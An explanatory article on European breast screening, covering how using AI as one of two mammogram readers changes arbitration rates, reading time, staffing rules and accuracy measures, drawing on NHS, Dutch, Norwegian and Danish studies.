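# Arbitration and staffing when AI replaces one of two readers in European breast screening

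## How double reading works and where AI enters it

Breast screening looks for cancer in women who have no symptoms. A radiographer takes X-ray images of both breasts, together called a mammogram, and trained readers judge from them whether the woman needs further tests. In the United States, one reader normally does this. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes the European standard as two readers, with a third person to decide when they disagree. This third step is called arbitration, and the people who take part in it are arbitrators.

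Most women who attend screening have no cancer, so most reading time goes on normal images. Several European programmes and trials have therefore given one of the two readings to artificial intelligence (AI), which roughly halves the routine reading done by people. It also changes which cases end in disagreement and usually increases their number, and a person still has to settle each one.

### From the first reading to the decision

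The NHS in the UK invites women for a mammogram every three years from the age of 50 until their 71st birthday. The standard examination has four images, two views of each breast. The first reader studies them and compares them with earlier mammograms, which should be to hand if the service has them, according to the NHS guidance for image readers, *Breast screening*. The reader then records an opinion of normal or recall. Recall means calling the woman back for further tests. The reader need not be a doctor. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) lists consultant radiographers and enhanced-level practitioners alongside radiologists and breast clinicians.

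A second reader then judges the same images. Services differ on whether they blind this reader to the first opinion, and European guidelines make no recommendation either way. In Scotland the second reader starts out blinded but may choose to see the first opinion. Only one of the five NHS services studied in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) blinded its second readers.

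*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* found signs that second readers who can see a colleague's decision to recall a woman tend to copy it. Where arbitrators review only disagreements, they never see these matching recalls, so more healthy women come back for tests. An AI that works from the images alone is always blinded to the other reader's decision. Where it replaces an unblinded reader, some of the extra disagreements may be ones that copying used to hide.

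*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* found that, in a southern region of the Dutch programme, the second reader raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 screens and recalls from 3.0% to 3.6%. That is eight more cancers and sixty more recalls per 10,000 screens. The Royal College of Radiologists' audit guide, *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*, gives a similar gain of about 10% in cancers and notes that recalls also rise unless there is arbitration or consensus. In *Double reading in breast cancer screening*, Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2020) conclude from the published evidence that the benefit depends on whether the readers are blinded to each other and on how the programme combines their decisions.

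After both readings and any arbitration, the woman either goes to an assessment clinic for more tests or returns to routine screening.

### Two rules for what reaches the arbitrators

Public Health England's *Arbitration guidance*, issued in 2016 and since withdrawn, defined arbitration as what happens when image readers do not reach consensus. Many services arbitrate more cases than this definition covers. NHS services set their own reading policy, and Warren and colleagues describe two main rules. Under discordant-only arbitration, the arbitrators see cases in which one reader would recall the woman and the other would not. Under all-recall arbitration, they see every case that either reader would recall, including those on which both agree.

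In an invented cohort of 10,000 women, two human readers agree to recall 300, disagree about 350 and pass the remaining 9,350 as normal. A discordant-only service sends the 350 to arbitration and the 300 straight to the clinic. An all-recall service sends all 650 to arbitration, so its arbitrators can also overrule a recall that both readers agreed on.

Real services vary around these figures. At the three discordant-only services that Kelly and colleagues studied, between 2.7% and 3.9% of women went to arbitration, and another 2.3% to 3.2% went directly to the clinic. The two all-recall services sent 5.6% and 12.1% of women to arbitration. The second rate is about twice the first under the same rule, so the workload also depends on how freely readers recall women. Readers may also adapt to the rule, recalling more women when they know that colleagues will check every recall. Warren and colleagues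 attributed the difference in readers' performance before arbitration between their two centres to the centres' different arbitration practices.

### The accuracy measures, on 10,000 women

Suppose that after arbitration 420 of the 10,000 women are recalled, and tests find cancer in 76 of them. Over the following three years or so, 30 of the women who were not recalled develop symptoms and are diagnosed before their next screen (interval cancers). Another 52 are found to have cancer when they attend the next scheduled screen (next-round cancers). These numbers are invented, but they are close to the results for two human readers plus arbitration in the study by Warren and colleagues, which analysed 45,602 women from two London centres and counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months.

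| | Cancer within 39 months | No cancer | All women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 76 | 344 | 420 |
| Not recalled | 82 (30 interval, 52 next-round) | 9,498 | 9,580 |
| Total | 158 | 9,842 | 10,000 |

The recall rate is the share of all women who are recalled, here 420 of 10,000, or 4.2%. The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found at the screen per 1,000 women, here 7.6. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of recalled women who have cancer, here 76 of 420, or 18%. More than four in five recalled women therefore face worry and extra tests without having the disease.

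Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the programme does not recall. In this cohort it was 96.5%, or 9,498 of 9,842 women. Even a change of one percentage point would affect about 98 women, which is more than the number of cancers found at screening.

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the programme recalls, and the same readings give very different values depending on which cancers are counted. Counting only the cancers found at the screen gives 76 out of 76, which is uninformative because this method always gives 100%. Adding the interval cancers gives 76 out of 106, or 72%, and adding the next-round cancers as well gives 76 out of 158, or 48%.

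An AI's measured sensitivity also depends on which cancers are counted. The system that Kelly and colleagues tested had a sensitivity of 91.3% when they counted only screen-detected cancers and 54.1% when they counted all three groups. A sensitivity of about 50% in a study with long follow-up is therefore not a sign of poor reading, and it should not be compared with 90% in a study with short follow-up. A sensitivity of 100% is not a realistic target with long follow-up, because some tumours found three years later will have been too small to see, or absent, on the earlier images. Researchers accept the lower figure because the longer count lets them examine whether an AI would have caught some of these cancers a screening round sooner.

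### Three places for the AI

When a programme uses AI as second reader, a person reads every mammogram first and the AI's recall decision replaces the second human reading. People then arbitrate under the local rule. Warren and colleagues tested this design with NHS readers. In the great majority of cases, the first reader and the AI both judge the mammogram normal, and no second person sees it. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. If both would recall the woman, an all-recall service also sends the case to arbitration, while a discordant-only service sends her to the clinic after a single human reading.

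In AI triage, by contrast, the AI gives each examination a risk score that determines whether one or two people read it, but its output does not count as a reader's opinion on recall. The Swedish randomised trial MASAI used this approach. Two people read each high-scoring examination, and the case can go to arbitration if they disagree. A low-scoring examination has only one human reader, so no disagreement between readers can arise, and the programme has to decide separately whether that reader's recalls need a colleague's agreement.

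When AI is an additional reader, two people still read every mammogram. The AI then checks the cases they would not recall and can send some of them to arbitration. This design saves no reading time and adds arbitration work, but it may find missed cancers. Programmes can also combine designs. SelectScience's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* describes a comparison of seventeen arrangements, in which using AI as both the second reader and an extra safeguard reader gave the best mix of saved work and earlier detection.

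The UK's EDITH trial is now comparing two of the designs directly. It plans to include 660,000 women and has one arm with AI in place of the second reader, one with AI triage and one with ordinary double reading, according to its ISRCTN registration, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*. The University of Warwick, which co-leads the trial, says a human expert will read every image and final decisions will be made through standard human arbitration.

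### The operating point

An AI for mammography produces a score, and somebody has to choose the operating point, which is the score above which a case counts as a recall. The Google system that both Kelly and colleagues and Warren and colleagues tested draws boxes around suspicious areas, scores each box, and uses the highest score for the whole examination. Readers see the boxes that score above the operating point but never the scores, so a box looks the same whether its score is just above the operating point or far above it.

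A lower operating point catches more cancers but also flags more healthy women, and each flag that the first reader does not share goes to the arbitrators. Choosing the operating point is therefore partly a staffing decision, because the same software can produce a manageable number of disagreements at one setting and an unmanageable number at another. Xi and Golden (2026) explain in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* that the Google team set the operating point separately for each service to allow for local differences in populations and workflows.

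A locally chosen threshold can still lead the AI to recall too many women. Kelly and colleagues tested the system at two London services in the winter of 2023–24, without affecting any woman's care, using thresholds based on mammograms from 2016. They wanted the AI's recall rate to stay within two percentage points of the first reader's, and the predicted arbitration rate to stay below 2.5 times the usual one. After about two weeks, the AI was recalling 11.3% of women at one service, where first readers recalled 3.8%, and 12.3% at the other, where first readers recalled 5.3%. At a rate of 12.3%, the AI would flag 1,230 of 10,000 women, not counting those recalled only by the first reader.

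After the team adjusted the AI's threshold, its rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, against 4.7% for the first readers at both services. One service had reached the target, but the other was still far from it. Kelly and colleagues suspect several causes, including newer X-ray machines and human readers who had become less likely to recall women since 2016. A service that adopts such a system cannot set the threshold once and plan its arbitration sessions around it for years.

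### Examinations that still need two people

Some mammograms never reach the AI. The Google system needs exactly one image of each of the four standard views. It cannot complete the analysis if a view is missing, and if there are two images of the same view, the operator has to choose between them. Its developers also exclude technical recalls, which are examinations that staff must repeat because the images are not good enough, and women with breast implants. In the study by Warren and colleagues, these exclusions removed 4,354 of 50,000 women, or 8.7%.

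Such women still need two human readers, so using AI as the second reader saves slightly less than half of the readings. Double reading of 10,000 women normally takes 20,000 readings. With AI, it takes 10,000 first readings plus 870 second readings for the excluded cases, a saving of about 46%. A service also has to keep a second reader available and have a way to route these cases to them. The excluded share can be larger in practice. In the London test, 1,612 of 10,878 examinations (about 15%) fell outside the analysis, although that count includes women who were not there for routine screening.

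### Why programmes want the change

The main reason for using AI is a shortage of staff. The NHS programme invited about 2.75 million women in 2024/25 and some 70% attended, according to LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*. At two readings each, that is nearly four million readings a year before any arbitration. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* says EDITH aims to find out whether one specialist could be enough for most images, which would free the other for tests and treatment.

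The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* reports that the UK is 32% short of the consultant radiologists it needs, or 2,313 full-time posts. The College expects the shortfall to reach 40% by 2030 if nothing changes, and forecasts that 22% of breast radiologists will retire within about five years. The UK has 10.3 radiologists per 100,000 people, against an EU average of 12.7. AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows* gives a range within the EU from 5.1 in Bulgaria to 27 in Sweden. Sweden has nonetheless hosted the best-known trial of AI triage, so a general shortage of radiologists cannot be the only reason for trialling AI.

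The census is an imperfect guide to breast screening because the 32% covers radiologists of every kind and leaves out the radiographers who read mammograms. Across radiology as a whole, over half of UK departments use AI to help interpret images, but nearly three-quarters of those report that it has had no effect on their workload so far.

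## Who arbitrated before AI, and how well it worked

Until August 2016, only doctors could arbitrate in the English screening programme. Hackney's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Are there characteristics associated with higher performing breast units*, explains that the third reader, or whoever led the group discussion, had to be a radiologist or a breast clinician. The Society of Radiographers describes the old rule similarly. Consultant radiographers were already reading mammograms and running assessment clinics, but they could not settle a disagreement between two readers.

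Public Health England's *New breast screening guidance enables radiographers to get involved in arbitration* (2016), which announced the end of the restriction, gave two reasons for the change, both about capacity: services could work more flexibly, and fewer readings would be delayed waiting for staff. The agency said that suitably skilled radiographers could arbitrate, but did not claim that they would do it better or worse than doctors.

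### The English criteria

Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) listed what an arbitrator should have or do:

- read more than 5,000 cases a year, including 4,000 screening mammograms and 1,500 first readings;
- have more than two years' experience in breast screening or, for a new consultant radiologist, full training with more than 5,000 cases read as a trainee;
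- take a full part in assessment clinics, including the decisions made there;
- regularly attend the multidisciplinary meetings that discuss screening cases;
- audit personal and team results, including interval cancers, and keep up professional training.

The director of screening had to approve each arbitrator and review the results every year. The document describes itself as based on expert opinion, and it cites no study showing that arbitrators who meet these criteria make better decisions.

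The paper describes a limited role for arbitrators, who see only the cases that a reader has already flagged and so cannot find a cancer that both readers missed. They can spare healthy women a recall, but it takes skill to do so without also sending home women who have cancer.

*Breast screening*, the general guidance for image readers, has since replaced the 2016 document and was last updated in March 2024. The criteria are almost the same, though two years of experience is now described as an ideal. A single arbitrator must be a third reader at consultant level, with "appropriate" experience, sensitivity and specificity. The guidance gives no figures for sensitivity or specificity, and Hackney notes that nobody has ever specified what they should be for a third reader.

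A consultant-level reader can be a radiographer rather than a doctor. The NHS Breast Screening Programme's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* distinguishes two senior grades of radiographer. Consultant practitioners work autonomously and help make clinical decisions about the women in their care, while advanced practitioners work under supervision to an agreed job plan. Two advanced practitioners may read the same mammogram as first and second reader, but no one below consultant level is qualified to arbitrate alone.

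Group arbitration is more permissive because the criteria apply only to the person who leads the panel. New or inexperienced readers can sit on the panel and learn from the cases. A service with one consultant and several advanced practitioners could therefore run a panel in which only the consultant meets all the criteria. A retired reader who returns only to read images would not meet them, because arbitrators should also take part in assessment clinics.

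The 2016 change in guidance seems to have had little effect at first. Hackney surveyed English screening units and found minimal impact on those that replied.

### The European recommendation

England's dispute over radiographers has few parallels elsewhere. *Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus* (Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues, 2017) describes double reading by radiographers as unique to the UK, with radiologists doing the reading in other countries. The review covers 26 papers, including eleven from Britain, four from the Netherlands and four from Norway. Only one is from Sweden, a trial of a newer X-ray technique, tomosynthesis, and none is from Denmark. The review therefore offers almost no basis for comparing English arbitrators with Swedish or Danish ones, though it may have missed Scandinavian work because it excluded papers that were not in English.

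European guidelines suggest double reading with consensus or arbitration, according to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*.

The evidence behind that advice is in the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019). The panel pooled three studies with 252,240 participants and estimated a sensitivity of 83% for double reading with consensus or arbitration, compared with 75% for single reading. Specificity was 96% for double reading and 95% for single reading. Per 1,000 women, double reading would find about one more cancer and produce about ten fewer false alarms.

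A second set of studies gave less favourable results on false alarms. Across seven cohorts, double reading found 37 more cancers per 100,000 screens, and three of these cohorts showed 48 fewer interval cancers. The four that reported recalls showed 482 more per 100,000, although the uncertainty range included no increase. Ten members of the panel called the benefit small, nine called it moderate and one abstained.

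None of this shows who should arbitrate. Two of the seven cohorts used consensus, three used arbitration and two used a mixture, and the panel pooled all seven. The three studies behind the accuracy estimates also used film mammograms, which most European programmes have since replaced with digital ones.

### Fewer recalls, at some cost in cancers

A 2018 study by Taylor-Phillips, Stinton and four colleagues examined double reading in 805,206 women screened at 33 English centres over a year. First readers wanted to recall 4.76% of the women, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. Arbitrators returned almost 17,000 of the women flagged by either reader, about a third, to routine screening, which brought the final recall rate to 4.08%.

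The centres found 7,055 cancers, 627 of which only the second reader had flagged. Double reading with arbitration therefore appeared to find more cancers than a first reader working alone, while recalling fewer women. The comparison is slightly unfair to the first reader, because if the arbitrators dismissed a cancer that the first reader had flagged, the woman had no further tests and her cancer was not counted. The study reports how many recalls arbitration prevented, but not how many of those recalls would have found a cancer.

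A Dutch study of 84,927 screens comes closer to answering that question because the programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed, which let the researchers see which disputed cases were cancers. According to Hackney and colleagues' summary, twelve radiologists at three units read the mammograms between 2009 and 2011, alternating monthly between blinded and unblinded second readings. A third radiologist who did not know the outcomes later judged each disputed case, and the researchers calculated what would have happened if that opinion had been final. They followed the women for two years.

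| | Blinded, every dispute recalled | Blinded, third reader decides | Unblinded, every dispute recalled | Unblinded, third reader decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 3.4% | 2.2% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screens | 7.5 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| Programme sensitivity | 83.2% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 72.7% |
| PPV | 22.3% | 31.2% | 23.2% | 27.5% |

For every 10,000 women read under blinded conditions, the third reader would have prevented about 120 recalls and missed seven cancers that the programme found, or one missed cancer for about every seventeen recalls avoided. Under unblinded reading, the third reader would have missed fewer cancers, and that loss could have been due to chance. The main weakness is that the third readers' decisions had no consequences for anyone. A radiologist who knows that a woman will go home because of one opinion may be more cautious.

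The same team tried a narrower rule, in which the third reader judged only disputed cases in a low-suspicion category. Under blinded reading, recalls would have fallen from 3.4% to 2.8% and sensitivity from 83.2% to 81.2%, though the drop in sensitivity could have been due to chance. On these rounded figures, about thirty women would have avoided recall for each additional cancer missed, a better ratio than when the third reader could dismiss any disputed case.

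Arbitration in practice also misses some cancers. Hackney and colleagues summarise Hofvind and colleagues' Norwegian study of just over a million screens between 1996 and 2005. Each reader scored the mammogram from 1 (normal) to 5 (malignant), and a score of 2 or more from either reader sent the case to a consensus meeting. The meetings dismissed 67% of the disputed cases and 18% of those that both readers had flagged. If a reader had given a score of 3 or more, the meeting could not dismiss the case without that reader's agreement.

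Of the 40,312 screens that the meetings dismissed, 117 were followed by an interval cancer. The dismissed screens made up about 4% of all screens but 6.5% of all interval cancers. Some of the 117 dismissals may still have been right, because a woman whose mammogram worries one reader is probably at higher risk than average, and her later cancer may not be at the spot that caused the worry.

An audit in the English East Midlands by Jenkins and colleagues, which Hackney and colleagues also describe, gives more reason to suspect missed opportunities. Reviewers looked back at the screening mammograms of women with interval cancers. They found uncertain or suspicious signs in 36.1% of women whom at least one reader had wanted to recall but who were not recalled, compared with 19.4% of women whom no reader had flagged.

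Most arbitrated cases are not cancer. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) audited two screening rounds in Coventry, Solihull and Warwickshire, where third readers handled 5,635 disputes and sent 27% of the women for assessment. The clinics found 128 cancers, or one for every 44 arbitrations, which made up 3.6% of all the cancers in the audit. *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013) found a larger share at King's College Hospital in London, where the readers had disagreed on 57 of 670 screen-detected cancers, or 8.5%.

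The cancers on which readers disagree tend to be small. In Coventry, 61% of the arbitrated cancers measured 15 mm or less, compared with 48% of those on which the readers had agreed. In the English cohort, the invasive cancers that only the second reader flagged averaged 14.2 mm, compared with 16.7 mm for the others, and were likely to be of lower grade. Finding a small cancer early can help a woman, but Yee reports in *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* that Taylor-Phillips and her colleagues warned that some of these additional cancers might never have caused harm. The number of cancers missed at arbitration therefore doesn't by itself measure the harm done.

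### What blinding changes

Arbitrators receive different cases depending on whether the second reader can see the first reader's opinion. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper and colleagues studied this among 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres. For about a third of the women, the second reader could not see the first opinion.

Second readers copied the first reader's decision only when it was to recall the woman. At a woman's first screen, when the first reader had chosen recall, an unblinded second reader agreed 74.7% of the time and a blinded one 69.8%. When the first reader had judged the mammogram normal, the second reader chose recall in about 2.3% of cases, whether or not they were blinded. Second readers seem to have been reluctant to contradict a colleague's decision to recall.

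After arbitration, blinded readings had a lower recall rate than unblinded ones (3.96% against 4.16%) and a higher PPV (22.1% against 20.6%). Sensitivity, counting interval cancers over three years, was almost identical at 82.4% and 82.6%. If blinding caused the difference, it prevented about 20 recalls per 10,000 women without a measurable loss of sensitivity.

Blinding may not have caused the whole reduction in recalls. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, although they read first and could not have copied the second reader's opinion. Centres that blind their readers may have more experienced staff or serve different women. Cooper and colleagues repeated the analysis at six centres that used both blinded and unblinded reading, where differences between centres matter less, and found a similar reduction.

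In the Dutch results, disagreements accounted for 57.2% of recalls under blinded reading and 29.1% under unblinded reading. When every woman the readers disagreed on was recalled, blinding raised sensitivity from 76.0% to 83.2%. A third reader would have brought sensitivity back to 76.0%, the same as unblinded reading without arbitration, but with about sixty fewer recalls per 10,000 women. With blinding, the programme could therefore find more cancers or recall fewer women, depending on how it resolved disagreements.

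In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries and colleagues examined 83,265 Scottish screens from 2015 to 2020. Second readers were more likely to agree with a first reader who was more experienced than they were, and less likely to agree with a junior one. Pairs who agreed less often created more work for the arbitrator, but agreement had no significant link with cancer detection or the overall recall rate.

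### Whether expertise makes a better arbitrator

The English criteria are based on the assumption that people arbitrate better if they read many mammograms, have several years' experience and work in assessment clinics. The assumption is plausible, but most of the evidence is about ordinary reading. Hackney and colleagues searched specifically for papers on arbitrators' reading volume, years of experience, meeting attendance and decision-making skills. Their synthesis contains no measured link between any of these and the cancers that arbitrators find or miss.

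Reading volume has the best indirect support. English readers who examine more cases a year recall fewer women and find as many cancers. Arbitration calls for similar restraint, but the cases are harder and someone has already raised a suspicion, so the result may not carry over. The European panel observed that double reading seemed to help most when readers were not highly experienced, and that it added recalls and false positives when both read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. This observation comes from comparing a handful of studies that differed in other ways, and it concerns the value of a second reader, not the skill of an arbitrator.

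Some evidence suggests that clinic work helps train readers. Khan, Smith and Wason report in an abstract from the *Symposium Mammographicum Conference 2021* that readers at Bradford fell into two groups, one with recall rates consistently below 5% and one above. The lower-recall group led the assessment clinics. The service then asked the higher-recall group to review mammograms that they had flagged but the second and third readers had judged normal. Their average recall rate fell from 5.28% to 4.7% as first readers and from 5.6% to 3.9% as second readers. They may have learned from seeing how disagreements were resolved, but the abstract describes no comparison group and gives no figures for missed cancers.

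The experience of the ordinary readers affects the arbitrator's workload. Sewell, McNeil and Savaridas compared two periods at a Scottish clinic for women with symptoms, in the *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024). An experienced team disagreed on 36 of 4,654 mammograms, or less than 1%. A later team with more inexperienced readers disagreed on 92 of 3,738, or 2.5%. These were not screening mammograms, and the periods were about five years apart, but the disagreement rate roughly tripled, which matters to a service planning arbitration sessions around new staff.

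In an Italian study, Caumo and colleagues reported that a single arbitrator with more than thirty years' experience would have cut recalls by 40.9%, the largest reduction that Hackney and colleagues found. The study lasted four months, and all the women went for assessment whatever the arbitrator decided. No less experienced arbitrator judged the same cases, so the study cannot show how much of the reduction came from experience.

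The Dutch study was suited to such a test because it assigned disputed cases at random, its radiologists had between one and fifteen years of screening experience, and the outcomes were known. But Hackney and colleagues report no results by level of experience.

Hackney's thesis provides the most direct evidence on whether the arbitrator's profession matters. She analysed routine data from all 80 English screening units and found no difference in average recall rates according to the profession of the person who arbitrated or led the consensus group. This counts against the idea that letting radiographers arbitrate would raise recall rates. It is weaker evidence on safety, because a unit's recall rate depends heavily on its first and second readers, and two units can recall the same number of women but miss different numbers of cancers. She did not analyse interval cancers.

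### One arbitrator or a panel

English services more often settle disagreements by group than by a single third reader. Of the 46 centres in the trial that supplied Cooper and colleagues' data, 33 used a consensus of two or more readers and 13 used a third reader. Panels take more staff time per case, but Hackney and colleagues found three explanations for their use in the British literature: panels suit a workforce of mixed professions, they let staff learn from difficult cases, and people believe that groups miss fewer cancers. The reviewers found no evidence for that belief, and no study that compared the accuracy of one independent arbitrator with that of a panel on disputed cases.

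Two older studies bear on the choice between arbitration and consensus, but they disagree about which leads to more recalls. In 1998, Blanks and colleagues compared British screening programmes by their reading policy, using the ratio of cancers found to cancers expected. Programmes with arbitration had higher ratios than those with consensus (1.18 against 1.00 for small invasive cancers at repeat screens), though the consensus programmes recalled fewer women. In a Dutch experiment, Groenewoud and colleagues found that consensus led to referral in 73.8% of cases and arbitration in 52.7%. The first study dates from the film era and compared whole programmes, which may have differed in many ways besides arbitration. The second used test cases, so the readers' decisions did not affect patients.

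Hackney's more recent analysis of the 80 units found no significant difference between arbitration strategies in recall rates, detection of small cancers or the ratio of cancers found to those expected. With only 80 units, the analysis could easily have missed a modest advantage for either a panel or a single arbitrator. But a service with too few consultants for a panel has no good evidence that a single arbitrator would do worse.

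The word "panel" covers very different procedures. In a Dutch programme that Duijm and colleagues studied, the two original readers first tried to reach agreement and succeeded in 45% of disputes. A panel took the rest and recalled the woman if even one member thought it necessary. Such a panel will recall more women than one that decides by majority, and probably more than many single arbitrators. Norwegian readers could block the dismissal of their own higher-scoring cases. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?* reports that consensus review reduced recalls without affecting cancer detection in a study by Nuala Healy and colleagues, but that result does not necessarily apply to other procedures.

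Discussion can also do harm. Hackney and colleagues cite research on groups in which one confident member dominates, or in which people adjust their opinion to what they think the others want to hear. Hukkinen and colleagues avoided this in a Finnish study by combining readers' opinions without letting them discuss the disputed cases. Wolf and colleagues also combined independent opinions, using majority and quorum rules, and found that larger groups caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. Both approaches need several people to read each case independently, which is difficult for a service that is short of readers. Wolf and colleagues also tested theirs only on a fixed set of cases.

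Researchers also tried replacing the arbitrator with software well before the current generation of AI. James and Cornford tested computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, on 240 disputed cases from 16,629 British screens in 2003 and 2004. The human arbitrators had recalled 47% of the women. The cases included 21 cancers, of which 13 were diagnosed at the time and eight later, though three of those eight were not the lesion in dispute. The software produced too many false prompts to take over the decision.

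## Simulations of how many more cases need arbitration

Since James and Cornford's test, most research has left arbitration to people and given the AI one of the two readings instead. Much of the evidence comes from simulations. Researchers take mammograms that a screening programme read years ago, run the AI on them and replace one reader's decision with the AI's. They can then count how often the AI and the remaining reader would have disagreed. This count is fairly reliable, but it is much harder to know what an arbitrator would have decided about the new disagreements, because nobody arbitrated those cases at the time.

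### A formula for the arbitration rate

Suppose the first reader would recall a share p of all women, the AI would recall a share q, and both would recall a share b. Then only the first reader would recall p − b of the women, and only the AI would recall q − b. Discordant-only arbitration covers these two groups, for a total of p + q − 2b. All-recall arbitration also covers the women both would recall, so its total is p + q − b. The same formulas work for two human readers if q is the share the second reader would recall.

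The arbitration rate therefore rises if the AI recalls more women than the reader it replaces, or if it agrees less often with the remaining reader about whom to recall. Norwegian data show that lower agreement alone can raise the rate. Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022), in *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, ran an AI on 122,969 examinations from two centres. Norway's consensus meetings follow the all-recall rule. Each reader flagged 5.8% of examinations on average and 8.8% went to a meeting, so both readers must have flagged 5.8 + 5.8 − 8.8 = 2.8%.

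Larsen and colleagues then replaced one reader with an AI that also flagged 5.8%. In another version, the AI flagged 10.1%. The Norwegian centres do not limit arbitration to cases where the readers disagree, so the bottom row of the table is calculated from the formula.

| | Two readers | One reader, AI flags 5.8% | One reader, AI flags 10.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both (b) | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
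| All-recall arbitration | 8.8% | 10.4% | 14.2% |
| Discordant-only arbitration | 6.0% | 9.2% | 12.5% |

When the AI flags as many women as a reader would, arbitration rises by 18% under the all-recall rule and by 53% under the discordant-only rule. If the AI passes as normal a woman whom both human readers would recall, and flags someone else instead, an all-recall service has two women to arbitrate instead of one. A discordant-only service has two instead of none, because with two human readers it would have sent the first woman straight to the clinic. The discordant-only service also starts from a lower arbitration rate, so the same number of extra cases is a larger relative increase.

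Raising the AI's share from 5.8% to 10.1% added 4,670 cases to the consensus meetings. These included eight more of the cancers that the programme had found and 23 more mammograms from women who later had an interval cancer. The meetings would have had to discuss about 150 extra cases for each additional cancer, even if they had recognised every one.

### The effect on reading time

Kelly and colleagues modelled replacing one of the two readers with AI in their five NHS services, using mammograms mostly from 2015 and 2016. The AI recalled 6.5% of women, compared with 5.5% for the first readers.

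Kelly and colleagues counted one arbitration as the work of five ordinary readings. They based this on a 2005 study by Khoo, Taylor and Given-Wilson, in which an arbitration took 132 seconds on average and a single reading took 25.

| | Two human readers | First reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary readings by people | 249,916 | 133,943 |
| Arbitrations | 7,740 | 12,408 |
| Arbitration time, in readings | 38,700 | 62,040 |
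| Total time, in readings | 288,616 | 195,983 |
| Arbitration's share of the total | 13% | 32% |

Ordinary readings fall by 46%, but total time falls by only 32% because arbitrations rise by 60%. The reading counts include readings of mammograms the AI could not analyse.

The AI saves 115,973 readings, one for each woman whose mammogram it can analyse, and adds 4,668 arbitrations. That is 24.8 readings saved for each added arbitration, so the saving would disappear only if one arbitration took as long as about 25 ordinary readings. The next table shows the result for other arbitration times.

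| Cost of one arbitration, in readings | Saving in total time | Arbitration's share of time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 8% |
| 5 | 32% | 32% |
| 10 | 21% | 48% |
| 15 | 13% | 58% |
| 25 | none | 70% |

The extra time needed for arbitration is uncertain. The times used here date from 2005, and the Aberdeen study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* gives an average of 59 seconds for an ordinary reading. If an arbitration still took 132 seconds, that would be little more than the time for two readings, and the saving would be about 39%. But arbitration may have become slower too.

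Panels, by contrast, increase the workload. If three people discuss a case and each spends as long as a single arbitrator would, the case takes as much time as 15 readings and the saving shrinks to 13%. A panel of five would eliminate the saving. A service that arbitrates by group should therefore time its own meetings before it relies on the 32% figure.

In this model, the arbitrators' workload rises by 60% however long each arbitration takes. Kelly and colleagues point out that some services have radiographers who read mammograms but do not arbitrate. In those services, much of the time saved could be that of radiographers who cannot take on the extra arbitration.

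### Where the extra flags and cancers come from

The AI was more sensitive than the first readers (54.1% against 43.7%) and slightly less specific (94.3% against 95.2%). Together, the first reader and the AI found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that two human readers had found. Most cancers in both groups were invasive or high-grade (93% of the 231 and 88% of the 40). The 231 additional cancers therefore do not seem to be mainly low-risk ones that might never have caused harm.

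But the 231 come with a large qualification, because Kelly and colleagues could model only how many cancers would reach arbitration or the clinic. They could not know which women with cancer an arbitrator would have sent home. The increase in detection they report, 17.7% for all-recall services and 20.2% for discordant-only services, depends on those decisions.

These decisions would often have been hard. The programme did not diagnose any of the 231 cancers at the time, so they must all be interval or next-round cancers. An arbitrator would have had to side with the AI on a mammogram that the first reader, and often a second person, had passed as normal.

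The AI also did not always mark the right place. It flagged about a quarter of interval cancers and a quarter of next-round cancers. At the two services where the researchers could check the location, it had marked the tumour in 58% of the flagged interval cancers and 53% of the flagged next-round cancers. At those rates, it would have correctly marked roughly 130 of the 231 cancers. If arbitrators had accepted only these, the gain would still be about three times the loss of 40. But they might have dismissed many of these too, because a mark on a barely visible tumour looks much like a false alarm.

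The extra arbitration would come from women who have been screened before. Among women screened for the first time, the AI recalled 7.1% and the first readers 11.8%, so an AI reader could reduce disagreements in this group. Among women with earlier mammograms, who made up 86% of the study, the overall figures imply recall rates of about 6.4% for the AI and 4.5% for the first readers. Human readers can compare these women's new images with the old ones, while the AI analyses only the four new images.

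The AI's recall rate also varied with the X-ray machine. It recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older model. A service's arbitration rate could therefore rise after it replaces its X-ray machines, even if the AI and the readers stay the same.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Other simulations have produced both much smaller and much larger increases. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, simulated replacing the first reader with AI in 257,671 examinations from Southern Denmark, where two independent readers had sent 2.9% of cases to arbitration. When they matched the AI's specificity to the first readers', it recalled 2.7% of women, as the first readers had, but arbitration still rose to 4.0%. By the formula, the share of women whom both readers would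 recall must have fallen by about half a percentage point. When they matched the AI's sensitivity instead, it recalled 4.0% of women and arbitration rose to 5.1%.

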